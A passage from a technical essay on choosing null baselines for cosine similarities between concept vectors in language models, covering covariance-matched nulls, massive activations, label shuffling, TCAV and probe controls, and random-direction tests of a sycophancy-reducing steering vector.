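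The paper compares the observed cosine of 0.155 with an isotropic chance level of 0.012 and a matched null of 0.070. The first figure is the average absolute cosine and the second is a 95th percentile, so the gap between the two nulls looks larger than it is. The isotropic 95th percentile would be 0.031. If the matched null is roughly normal, its standard deviation is 0.036, and the z-score of the observed cosine falls from 9.9 under the isotropic null to 4.3 under the matched null. The cosine passes the stricter test, and the direction estimates are reliable, with a split-half reliability of 0.99 for each.

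This null is much narrower than the one with a 95th percentile of 0.26, probably because it keeps one of the measured directions fixed. Activations vary little along the chat model's refusal direction, so matched random directions rarely point along it. A spread of 0.036 corresponds to a fixed direction that accounts for 0.13 percent of the variance.

The base model's refusal direction therefore has a little in common with the later one. By comparison, the model's moral directions before and after the same training have a cosine of about 0.76. The null doesn't show what the two refusal directions share, which could be the topics of the harmful requests.

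At the decision token, Reblitz-Richardson compares the refusal direction with one that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The cosine is 0.10 on OLMo-3, 0.08 on Llama and 0.32 on Qwen, and the 95th percentiles of the matched nulls are 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42, so none of the cosines exceeds chance. I don't think the two low values support the paper's claim of active separation between refusal and judgment. If the nulls are roughly normal, unrelated directions would have an absolute cosine of 0.10 or less about 37 percent of the time on OLMo-3, and 0.08 or less about 24 percent of the time on Llama. Evidence of active separation would require cosines closer to zero than chance usually produces, as Elsayed and colleagues found for their subspaces.

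### When all the random directions are nearly the same

On some activations, the matched null is so strict that almost no cosine could pass. Reblitz-Richardson reports the following values for one set of content activations per model. The last column gives the participation ratio after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a fix discussed below.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | PR | 95th percentile of chance cosines | PR after standardizing |
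|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |

The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens, usually the first token of a text or one with little meaning. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and that a single input coordinate controls whether they appear in models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. They also seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it.

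If one axis holds nearly all the variance, a draw from N(0, Σ) is approximately a random number times that axis. After scaling to length 1, the draw points almost exactly along the axis in one direction or the other, so the cosine between two draws is close to 1 or −1. Qwen's difference-of-means vectors for two moral datasets have an absolute cosine of 0.90, which would be 54 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. The matched null shows that the shared outliers could produce such a value by themselves. But it would give the same result if the two datasets did share a moral direction, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

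Qwen has a participation ratio of 1.0, even though its largest coordinate holds only 59 percent of the variance, because the ratio depends on eigenvalues and one eigenvector can involve several coordinates. Suppose two coordinates are (0, 0) on most tokens and (3, 4) on the rest. They hold 36 and 64 percent of the variance, but all of it lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Massive activations behave similarly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the affected coordinates consistently spike together, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the resulting activation has nearly the same direction for different inputs.

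A coordinate's share of the variance is therefore only a lower limit on the largest eigenvalue's share, so checking only the coordinates can underestimate the problem. If Qwen's largest eigenvalue held just 59 percent of the variance, the participation ratio would be at least 1.9. Its ratio rounds to 1.0, so the eigenvalue must hold at least 95 percent. Llama's ratio of 1.5 puts its largest eigenvalue's share between 67 and 82 percent, more than twice the largest coordinate's share.

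Qwen's content tokens have a participation ratio of 33 or 42 in the first table and 1.0 in the second. A few unusual tokens could account for the difference. For example, if 240 activations have a participation ratio of 40 and one of them is replaced by an activation at 100 times the typical distance from the mean, the new activation supplies about 98 percent of the variance and the ratio falls to 1.05.

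*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides independent evidence from 25 models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few axes account for 95 percent of the variance. These layers also have outlier coordinates, with values up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Unlike Reblitz-Richardson, Li and Subramani find no such concentration of variance in Llama. They recorded activations only at chosen words, and Llama places a special start token before the text, where a massive activation can occur without affecting any word. Qwen models have no such token, so the first real word may carry the massive activation. This might explain the disagreement, but neither study tests it.

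### A positive control that fails

A researcher can detect an uninformative null by testing a case that should pass. Reblitz-Richardson does this with three moral directions, each computed from a different dataset. The test scales a direction to length 1, projects it onto a subspace, and measures the length of the projection, which is the absolute cosine when the subspace has one dimension. Each moral direction should project strongly onto the subspace that the other two span.

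The test can detect moral content at OLMo-3's content tokens, where the projections have lengths of 0.52 to 0.64, well above the null's 95th percentile of about 0.26. The refusal direction's projection onto the moral subspace is only 0.14, and this low value is therefore informative.

At the decision token, the moral directions have projection lengths of only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Because these known positives fail the test, a low projection for refusal would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality. They fail mainly because the participation ratio is only 14.7. A random direction in about 15 effective dimensions has a typical projection of √(3/14.7), or 0.45, onto any three of them. The largest coordinate at this token holds only 0.2 percent of the variance, so a massive activation is not the cause.

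The comparison is slightly biased against the control, because each moral direction is projected onto two directions and each random direction is projected onto three. Multiplying the null by √(2/3) to correct for this gives about 0.455, which is within the control's range. The control still doesn't clearly exceed chance, so the test is uninformative.

A low participation ratio doesn't always make the control fail. At GPT-OSS's decision token, the ratio is about 9, but the moral directions reach 0.53, above the null of 0.48. A low ratio is a reason to run the control, but the control's result should determine whether the test is usable.

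### Standardizing each coordinate

When massive activations are the problem, Reblitz-Richardson divides every coordinate by its standard deviation, estimated from tokens without the outliers. This rescaling also changes the observed cosine, so the researcher must recompute both the concept vectors and the null in the new coordinates.

Standardizing gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so five coordinates that always spike together can contribute at most 5 of the 4,096 units of variance. Unlike whitening, it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, so the participation ratios in the table rise only to between 39 and 94, not to the full number of dimensions. A ratio of 39 implies a chance spread of 0.16, so on Qwen a cosine of 0.15 in the standardized coordinates would still be ordinary, but a cosine of 0.6 would not.

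Reblitz-Richardson checks the standardization on OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate, and reaches the same conclusion with and without it. This shows that standardizing does little harm where it isn't needed, but not that the standardized results for Qwen and Llama are right. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes unevenness that may be a real property of the model.

A second repair removes the dominant coordinates altogether, and in one case it gives the opposite result from standardizing. The test was whether the refusal direction projects less strongly onto the moral subspace than control directions do. Refusal projects more strongly than the controls after standardizing (0.20 versus 0.10), but less strongly after the dominant coordinates are removed (0.21 versus 0.45 to 0.55). The results differ because the controls' values depend on the repair, while refusal's value hardly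 changes. The same reversal appears on Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can settle such a case, and recommends measuring at a different token or with a different prompt format.

All these findings about failures and repairs come from one research program, which demonstrates the saturated null on two models and the failed control mainly on OLMo-3. It doesn't estimate how many failures it missed. But matching the null to the data has had a large effect elsewhere too. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families. Shuffling the words gives a null of 0.025. A second null, which preserves how far each word's vector is displaced and randomizes only the direction, gives 0.636. The second null isn't drawn from a measured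 covariance, but it reduces the overlap left to explain from 0.67 to 0.06.

### Which activations should supply the covariance

Elsayed and colleagues estimated Σ from data for the whole task, while Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, used only the two conditions they were comparing. They recorded neurons in patients who steered an avatar after moving prey, and compared the activity patterns for the avatar's position with those for the prey's. The overlap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the overlap for random subspaces drawn from the combined covariance (p < 0.001).

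For concept vectors, the covariance can be estimated from neutral text, such as web pages. This covariance can't include the effect of the honesty labels, but it includes variation in topic and style that a set of short, templated prompts may lack. Its dominant axes could then differ considerably from those of the concept data, and the chance cosine could be too large or too small. The token position also matters, because OLMo-3's participation ratio is at least 40 at content tokens and 14.7 at the decision token.

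The other option is to use the honest and dishonest examples themselves, which have the right format and position. But their variance includes the concept. With two groups of equal size and a difference of means v,

Σ_total = Σ_within + vvᵀ/4,

where Σ_within is the average covariance inside the groups. The second term adds variance along the honesty vector itself, so the random directions tilt toward it. Suppose the activations vary equally along 40 axes within each group, and the difference between the groups lies along another axis and accounts for a fifth of the total variance. The participation ratio then falls from 40 to 18, and the chance spread rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The more strongly the concept affects the activations, the harder it becomes for its vector to pass the test.

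Subtracting each group's own mean before computing the covariance removes the variance due to the concept difference between the groups, but also removes every other average difference between them. For example, if the honest answers are longer than the dishonest ones, the random directions will no longer reflect that difference, and a cosine produced by length alone will look more surprising. Computing the covariance from neutral prompts in the same template, recorded at the same token, avoids adding the concept's variance while keeping the format. It also keeps the variation in length if the neutral prompts vary in length as much as the concept examples.

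## Shuffling labels and refitting the direction

To build a label-permutation null, a researcher shuffles the concept labels, which makes them meaningless, and refits the directions using the original activations and fitting method. The researcher doesn't have to choose a covariance for these chance directions.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has one set of examples labelled honest or dishonest and a separate set labelled polite or blunt, and the two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.15. The test has five steps:

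1. Keep all activations fixed. Shuffle the honesty labels among the examples in the honesty set, so that the number of "honest" examples stays the same. Shuffle the politeness labels in the politeness set independently.
2. Refit both directions with the method that produced the real ones, including the same regularization and preprocessing.
3. Compute the cosine between the two refitted directions.
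4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count the exceedances, which are the shuffled cosines at least as far from 0 as the observed one, and compute

p = (1 + exceedances) / (1 + repeats).

If 133 of 1,000 shuffled cosines are at least 0.15 in absolute value, the two-sided p-value is 134/1,001, or 0.13. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) uses the one-sided version, which counts only shuffled cosines at least as large as the observed one.

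The added 1s count the real labelling along with the 1,000 shuffled ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are no different from shuffled ones, so the observed cosine is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001. Without the 1s, the p-value could be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

Any choice that depended on the labels should be repeated for each shuffle. For example, a researcher who reports the largest cosine among 32 layers should use each set of shuffled labels to refit the direction at all 32 layers, then record the largest cosine. Comparing the observed maximum with these maxima accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, so it is usually less strict than multiplying the p-value by 32.

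The test takes little compute for differences of means, but a probe has to be retrained for every shuffle. Each shuffled difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, so the dot product between two of them depends only on the dot products between activations. The researcher can compute those once and reuse them for every shuffle.

### What the shuffle keeps and what it breaks

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts, the activations with their mean and covariance, any massive activations, the number of examples and the fitting method. The null distribution therefore has the right width for probe directions too, unlike one made of random draws from N(0, Σ). Shuffling breaks every link between labels and activations, including links through text length or topic.

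Shuffling the labels leaves the concept in the activations. A shuffled group still contains honest and dishonest answers in slightly unequal numbers, so its direction can point partly along the real honesty vector. *SteerCheck* calls this alignment leakage.

The null hypothesis is that neither set of labels has anything to do with the activations, so a large cosine can lead to rejection even if only the honesty labels are meaningful. In the layer where the variance of axis i is proportional to 1/i, shuffling both sets of labels gives a spread of 0.144, so a cosine of 0.35 has a z-score of 2.4. But if the honesty vector is real and points along the first axis, meaningless politeness labels produce a spread of about 0.33, and the same cosine has a z-score of only about 1. Someone who wants to claim that both concepts contribute should also shuffle each set of labels while keeping the other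 vector fixed, and report the largest of the three p-values.

When the same examples carry both sets of labels, the shuffle should keep each example's two labels together. In an earlier example, the honesty and politeness labels agreed on 35 of 50 pairs, which was enough to produce a cosine of 0.40. Joint shuffles preserve that agreement, so the null distribution centres on 0.40. It would centre on 0 if the two sets were shuffled independently, because that destroys the agreement.

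The same applies when two concept vectors share a control group. If the researcher shuffles the labels "honest", "polite" and "neutral" across all three groups and subtracts the shuffled neutral mean from the other two means, the null distribution of the cosine similarity is centred near 1/2 for groups of equal size, as the algebra predicts. Distance from 0 then doesn't measure how extreme the observed cosine is, so the two-sided p-value is twice the smaller one-sided p-value.

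How the labels are shuffled matters when they exclude one another. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fit concept vectors to images of coloured shapes and often find negative cosines between colours that can't occur in the same object. They conclude that the vector for red also stands for "not blue" and "not green". The negative cosines may come partly from how the vectors are fitted. The negative examples are random images, which contain all the colours, so each vector is roughly one colour's mean minus the overall mean. With three colours, that subtraction alone gives an average cosine of −1/2. Shuffling the three colour names across a single dataset would reproduce the −1/2, but shuffling the red/not-red and blue/not-blue labels independently would not.

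### Groups, templates and paired prompts

A shuffle is valid only if the shuffled data would be as likely as the real data under the null hypothesis. This assumption, called exchangeability, often fails for concept datasets because their examples aren't independent.

Suppose that 100 sentences come from ten documents, and every sentence in a document has the same labels. The researcher should then shuffle the labels between whole documents, keeping each document's sentences together. Suppose also that a fifth of the variance lies between documents, and that all the variation is spread over a very large number of axes. For two concepts with unrelated labels on these same sentences, the chance spread of the cosine is about 0.12 when single sentences are shuffled and about 0.33 when documents are shuffled. Shuffling single sentences would therefore make an ordinary cosine of 0.25 seem like a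 discovery.

If each template occurs with both labels, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each template. This keeps each template's share of honest examples the same, so if one template contains mostly honest examples, the vectors fitted to the shuffled labels still include that template's effect.

Restricting the shuffle can also control for a confound, but only one that the researcher has thought to include. In the opening example, text length alone produced the cosine of 0.15, and an unrestricted shuffle might not account for this. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar length preserves the link between label and length, so the null distribution is centred near 0.15.

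With paired prompts, a shuffle may only swap the two labels within a pair. For a difference of means, each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so this shuffle is the same as the sign-randomized null. Ignoring the pairs can distort the test badly. Suppose 90% of the variance comes from the topic, which both prompts in a pair share, and lies along ten axes, while the rest is spread equally over 200 others. The topic cancels in the real difference vectors but not in freely shuffled ones. For vectors from separate datasets, free shuffling therefore gives cosines with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.07 for swaps within pairs. The cosine of 0.15 has a z-score of 0.5 under free shuffling and 2.1 under swaps within pairs.

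Restrictions also reduce the number of labellings. Two datasets with five pairs each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labellings. Reversing the labels in all ten pairs leaves the cosine unchanged, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A dataset with ten documents, five of them honest, has only 252 labellings.

### Shuffling the pairing between finished vectors

A different test starts with two sets of finished vectors that have a natural match between them. It shuffles only the pairing, without changing the concept labels or refitting any vectors.

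Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, use label shuffling to test whether a model trained on images without captions connects the written word "tiger" with tigers. To find a direction for each word, they print each of 200 class names on 96 background photographs, subtract the model's response to scrambled lettering in the same place, average the differences, and subtract the mean over all 200 names. The direction for the animal is the mean activation on photographs of tigers minus the mean over 1,000 classes of photographs.

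The average cosine over the 200 matched pairs is 0.234 in the model DINOv3-H, 0.120 in the larger DINOv3-7B, and 0.005 in an untrained network. To build the null distribution, the researchers randomly reassign classes to words 2,000 times and recompute the average each time. They use the same formula for the p-value. Random pairings average close to 0 because the word directions sum to zero after centring.

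A pairing shuffle supports the claim that a word's direction is closer to its own class than to other classes. A label-permutation test supports the claim that the labels carry information that aligns the directions, but that information could be common to every concept. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors from an earlier section show the difference. Both consisted largely of a generic response to being asked to apply an ethical framework. If someone built the two vectors separately in English and in French, the English and French Kantian vectors would probably pass a label-permutation test. A pairing shuffle would compare their cosine with that between the English Kantian vector and the French utilitarian one, which might be nearly as high.

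Shuffling the pairings can't test a single cosine, such as the one between honesty and politeness, because there is no other pair to swap with. Two pairs allow only two pairings, but the eight concepts in the cross-modal steering study would allow 40,320, which is plenty.

Gjølbye and colleagues also restrict the shuffle when they compare which words two models treat as similar, swapping the words' identities only among words of equal length. In every comparison, the two models agree more than they do in any of 1,000 shuffles, even when one of them is the untrained network, which has not learned what any word means. They attribute much of the agreement between image models to the shared shapes of the letters. Matching for length removes only one of the ways similar spelling produces similar vectors.

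### Random concepts and control tasks

Kim and colleagues introduced meaningless concepts to this field. They wanted to know whether an image classifier uses a given concept, for instance whether it uses stripes to recognize zebras. Their TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which a small step along the stripes vector raises the classifier's output for "zebra". A direction without consistent influence should score about 0.5.

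Because any set of images yields a vector, "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" refits the stripes vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. The reasoning is that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across the refits. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5.

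The accuracy of a linear probe has a related problem. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly, including a shuffled one, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the labelled concept. Even accuracy on new data can come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

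A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points).

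In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need controls but object to this one. The control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, so it lacks the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorize badly, and they see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available and, as a control, measuring how much more information the activations give about the tag than the word alone does. For multilingual BERT, the estimated gain over standard word embeddings was positive in only five of eleven languages.

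I find the objection persuasive about what a representation contains, but Hewitt and Liang's narrower result still holds. If a probe can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about how the model organizes parts of speech. However, neither side's control provides a baseline for a direction, because selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, and the directions of two highly selective probes can have any cosine similarity. The design of the random labels does carry over to concept vectors. Hewitt and Liang randomize by word rather than by occurrence, for the same reason that a researcher should shuffle documents rather than sentences.

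### The t-test's false positives

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on the image classifier GoogLeNet, using concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class: colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark". The t-test was significant in every case, a false positive rate of 100 percent.

They argue that the t-test underestimates the variance of the null distribution, which isn't normal either. The shared-data algebra suggests another problem with the test. Suppose the concept set is 50 randomly chosen images, and each of 500 refits compares them with 300 new random images. For difference-of-means vectors, the 50 shared images give any two refits an expected cosine of 1/(1 + 50/300), or 0.86. The 500 vectors therefore all point in roughly the same arbitrary direction, which is unlikely to have a score of exactly 0.5. If the scores have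 a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 has a standard error of 0.0045, so even an average of 0.51 gives a p-value of about 0.03. The t-test treats the 500 refits as independent evidence about the concept, although they all use the same concept images.

Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels among the images, refit the classifier, and record how often a shuffled vector's score is at least as far from neutral as the real vector's. They leave out the added 1s, so their p-value can be 0. They also compute the score differently, by taking a step of fixed length along the vector and checking whether the predicted probability of the class goes up, instead of relying on the gradient.

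With both changes, the false positive rate was 5 percent for colour and 13 percent for texture, and 0 for both after correction for multiple tests. The uncorrected rates for texture show how much each change contributes:

| Null hypothesis test | New score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, vector refitted | 13% | 60% |
| Uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

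The first two rows are relevant to the choice of baseline. Uniformly random directions gave three times as many false positives as shuffled labels under the new score, and a third more under the old one. These tests measure a direction's effect on a prediction, so the ratios may differ for cosines.

The sample is small. All six rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which is consistent with testing three textures at five layers, so 13 percent would be two cases out of 15. Even if each test had the intended false alarm rate of 5 percent, 15 independent tests would produce at least two false alarms about 17 percent of the time.

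Chance can't explain the 60 percent, but these results may not all be errors. The permutation test rejects the hypothesis that the texture labels are unrelated to the activations. That hypothesis is false in any network that recognizes textures, whether or not texture matters for the output for "shark". A real texture vector may affect that output more than shuffled vectors do simply because it points in a direction that the network uses for something. Pfau and colleagues also had no ground truth, since they picked the two classes for their apparent irrelevance.

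Nicolson and colleagues keep the t-test but modify it. They fit 30 vectors per concept and compare their average score with that of vectors fitted to separate one random set of images from another. This is a better reference than a fixed 0.5, but the 30 vectors still share one set of concept images, so a meaningless concept could pass the test for the reason given above. In another experiment, they test whether concept vectors at different layers have the same effect, using fitted random vectors and uniformly random directions as separate baselines.

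### How much the vectors vary

Refitting a concept vector with different random images changes the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its total variance across refits falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirm this with images, tables, text and image–text models, with N between 10 and 300. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing.

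The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize as the vector does. Some images lie close to the point where the concept has no effect, and a tiny change in the vector flips their vote from positive to negative. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the score over several runs with a moderate number of examples each. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose computing a single vector from all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, so that an image near that point counts as about a half. Cosine similarity has no such threshold and changes smoothly with the two vectors, so it becomes more stable as they do.

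A vector's stability is still no evidence that it is meaningful. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and increase only the number of random ones. The vector converges to a limit that depends on those concept examples, and it would converge even if they had been picked at random. A typical concept in Broden, the image collection that many of these studies use, has about 50 examples. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept, fitted to different image collections, had low cosine similarity. This raises the question of how far below 1 the cosine can fall before two vectors count as different.

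### Two tests on one cosine

Sikora and colleagues ask whether emotional meaning has the same structure in Polish, English and French. They use lists of words that people have rated for valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how exciting it is) and dominance (how much in control it makes one feel). Their vectors are word embeddings, one fixed vector per word, from models that other researchers had aligned so that translations lie close together.

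For each language and rating, they fit a direction along which the rating increases. For the tests, coordinate j of this direction is the covariance between the rating and coordinate j of the embeddings, divided by the variance of that embedding coordinate. This resembles a difference of means, but the labels are numbers and each coordinate is rescaled. They then compute the cosine between the directions for two languages and run two tests on it.

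The alignment test, described at the start of this section, shuffles the ratings among the words within each language, refits both directions, and gives a null distribution centred on 0. A small p-value means the directions agree more than we would expect if the ratings were meaningless.

The difference test keeps each word's rating and shuffles the language labels instead. It pools the two lists, splits the words at random into two groups of the original sizes, fits a direction to each group, and computes the cosine between the two directions. Because both groups come from the same pool, their directions nearly coincide and the null distribution lies near 1. A small p-value means that the observed cosine is lower than nearly all the cosines from random splits.

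All seven comparisons passed the alignment test with p < 0.001. The study used 1,000 shuffles, so no shuffled cosine reached the observed one in any comparison. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the cosines, which the researchers computed by resampling the words. The French list has no dominance ratings.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
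| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | – |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |

The study presents the difference tests as plots, without p-values. The intervals can't replace these tests, because noise lowers the cosine between two fitted directions and an interval centred on the observed cosine doesn't correct for this. This matters most for French, which has 993 usable words, compared with 3,584 for Polish and 13,541 for English. Noise may explain some of the drop from 0.88 to about 0.75 for valence. The difference test accounts for this because one of its shuffled groups also has only 993 words.

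A researcher who ran only the alignment test would report that English and Polish speakers share a concept of dominance, while one who ran only the difference test might report that they don't. A cosine of about 0.68 outside both nulls would mean that the directions partly overlap. If it were above the alignment test's null but within the difference test's null, the data would be consistent with a single shared direction. If it were within both, the nulls would have to overlap, which would mean there are too few examples to tell agreement from chance.

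The same two tests work for claims about language models, such as the claim that false statements about geography and false statements about ethics share one direction. Cosines under the second null may then be well below 1, as they would be for the speech model discussed earlier, where two estimates of the anger direction had a cosine of only 0.65.

Sikora and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the difference test. The lists contain different kinds of words, so languages aren't really exchangeable between them. Suppose each word has two coordinates, both with variance 1, and its rating in both languages is its first coordinate. The fitted direction is (1, 0) if the coordinates are uncorrelated in one list, and (1, 0.8) if their correlation is 0.8 in the other. The cosine between these directions is 0.78, although people rate words by the same rule in both languages.

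The researchers also look at which words lie along the difference between two directions. For arousal, the Polish side contains words for killing and illness, and the English side contains words for decoration and sightseeing. But other clusters consist of Polish towns, American counties or Québécois surnames, which probably reflect the texts used to train the embeddings and have little to do with emotion. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with matched bilingual word lists. The shuffle could then swap the language labels within each translated pair, so that both groups always cover the same meanings.

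## Three kinds of random direction tested against one steering vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan measured alignment leakage, the tendency of directions fitted to shuffled labels to point partly along the real concept vector. They compared one steering vector with 960 random directions of three kinds and recorded each direction's cosine with the real vector and its effect on the model's answers.

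### Directions that disturb the model equally

The steering vector is meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. It is the average activation difference at layer 28 over 128 pairs of examples. The study draws 320 directions of each kind:

- Isotropic directions are uniform on the sphere.
- Principal-component directions are uniform within the eight-dimensional subspace in which activations vary most. They amount to a crude covariance-matched null, with eight equal eigenvalues and no variance elsewhere.
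- Sign-randomized directions are averages of the same 128 differences, each flipped in sign with probability one half.

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so *SteerCheck* doesn't match the directions on length. It scales each one until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a direction v multiplied by a small number c, the divergence is

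κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If g is the direction in which a behaviour score rises fastest, scaled by the rate of increase, steering changes the score by about c vᵀg. Solving the first equation for c and substituting gives

effect ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv).

Once κ is fixed, the effect depends only on where v points. Every direction in the study has a κ between 0.09 and 0.11.

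The behaviour score is the difference between the model's logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) for the non-sycophantic and the sycophantic answer. The real vector raises this score by 4.23 on average. The p-values in the table include Holm's correction for three comparisons.

| Null directions | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that match or beat the real vector | Corrected p-value |
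|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Principal-component | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The isotropic spread matches the formula, since Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions and 1/√5,120 is 0.014. For the principal-component draws, if the real vector lay entirely in the same eight-dimensional subspace, its cosines with them would have a spread of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured spread is 0.338, which implies that about 90 percent of the vector's squared length lies in that subspace. A concept vector outside the subspace would have cosines near zero with all such draws, so this null would be no stricter than the isotropic one.

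The study set its threshold at 0.01 in advance. The real vector passes against the first two kinds of random direction and narrowly fails against the third, where two exceedances instead of four would have given a p-value of 0.009. An initial run with 100 draws per kind could not have met the threshold, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.03.

A second requirement concerned the examples on which steering worked worst. The real vector failed it against all three kinds of random direction, but this failure is hard to interpret because the researchers never established how strong an effect was needed to pass.

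### Why flipped differences keep their direction

Randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences makes their mean much shorter, but scaling it back up also enlarges whatever component remains along the real mean. Suppose half the pair differences are (3, 4) and the other half are (3, −4), so their real mean is (3, 0). After random flips of 100 pairs, the first coordinate of the mean is typically about 0.3 in size and the second about 0.4. With 10,000 pairs, they are about 0.03 and 0.04. The flipped mean shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but its typical angle to the real mean doesn't change.

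The general argument has the same form. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences, let u be their mean scaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along the mean. A sign-randomized vector is

v = (s₁d₁ + … + sₙdₙ)/n,

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Its component along u is (s₁p₁ + … + sₙpₙ)/n, which has mean zero and standard deviation rms(p)/√n. Here rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average square. The length of v is typically rms(|d|)/√n. Dividing the first by the second cancels √n:

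standard deviation of cos(v, u) ≈ A = rms(p) / rms(|d|).

A is the fraction of a typical pair's length that lies along the mean direction. In the example it is 3/5, or 0.6. For the sycophancy vector it is 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577.

Although n cancels from the formula, A can still depend on n when the pairs' differences share no common direction. If all 128 differences were equally long and perpendicular to one another, A would be 1/√128, or 0.09. The actual value is almost seven times as high.

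*SteerCheck* checks the formula on 21 cases, using three sets of example pairs at seven layers each. Across these cases, the spread in simulated flips ranges from 0.44 to 0.92, and 15 to 48 percent of the flipped vectors have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. A predicts the spread with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. It is slightly too low for the smallest spreads and too high for the largest, because the length of a flipped vector also varies from draw to draw. All 21 cases come from two related Qwen models, so A may behave differently in other models.

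A high value of A can have two causes. Since the average of the pᵢ is the length of the mean difference d̄,

A² = (|d̄|² + variance of p) / (average of |d|²).

The first term is large when the pairs consistently differ in the same way, and the second is large when their differences vary a lot along the mean direction, even if half of them point against it. The size of the mean is therefore a poor guide to A. The researchers first tried to predict the spread from a signal-to-noise ratio, but its correlation with the spread was only 0.26 across the 21 cases.

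### Two readings of a failure

If a concept vector fails to beat sign-randomized directions, its effect may not be specific to the concept. Averages of the same activations with meaningless labels work about as well, so the labels seem to contribute little. The failure could also come from alignment leakage, where the null directions contain the concept. A sign-randomized vector with a cosine of 0.9 to the real one is nearly the same vector, so its success isn't evidence against the original.

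The four draws that beat the sycophancy vector have cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it. None of the many draws far from the vector matched it, though some should have if direction didn't matter. This favours leakage as the explanation for the failed test.

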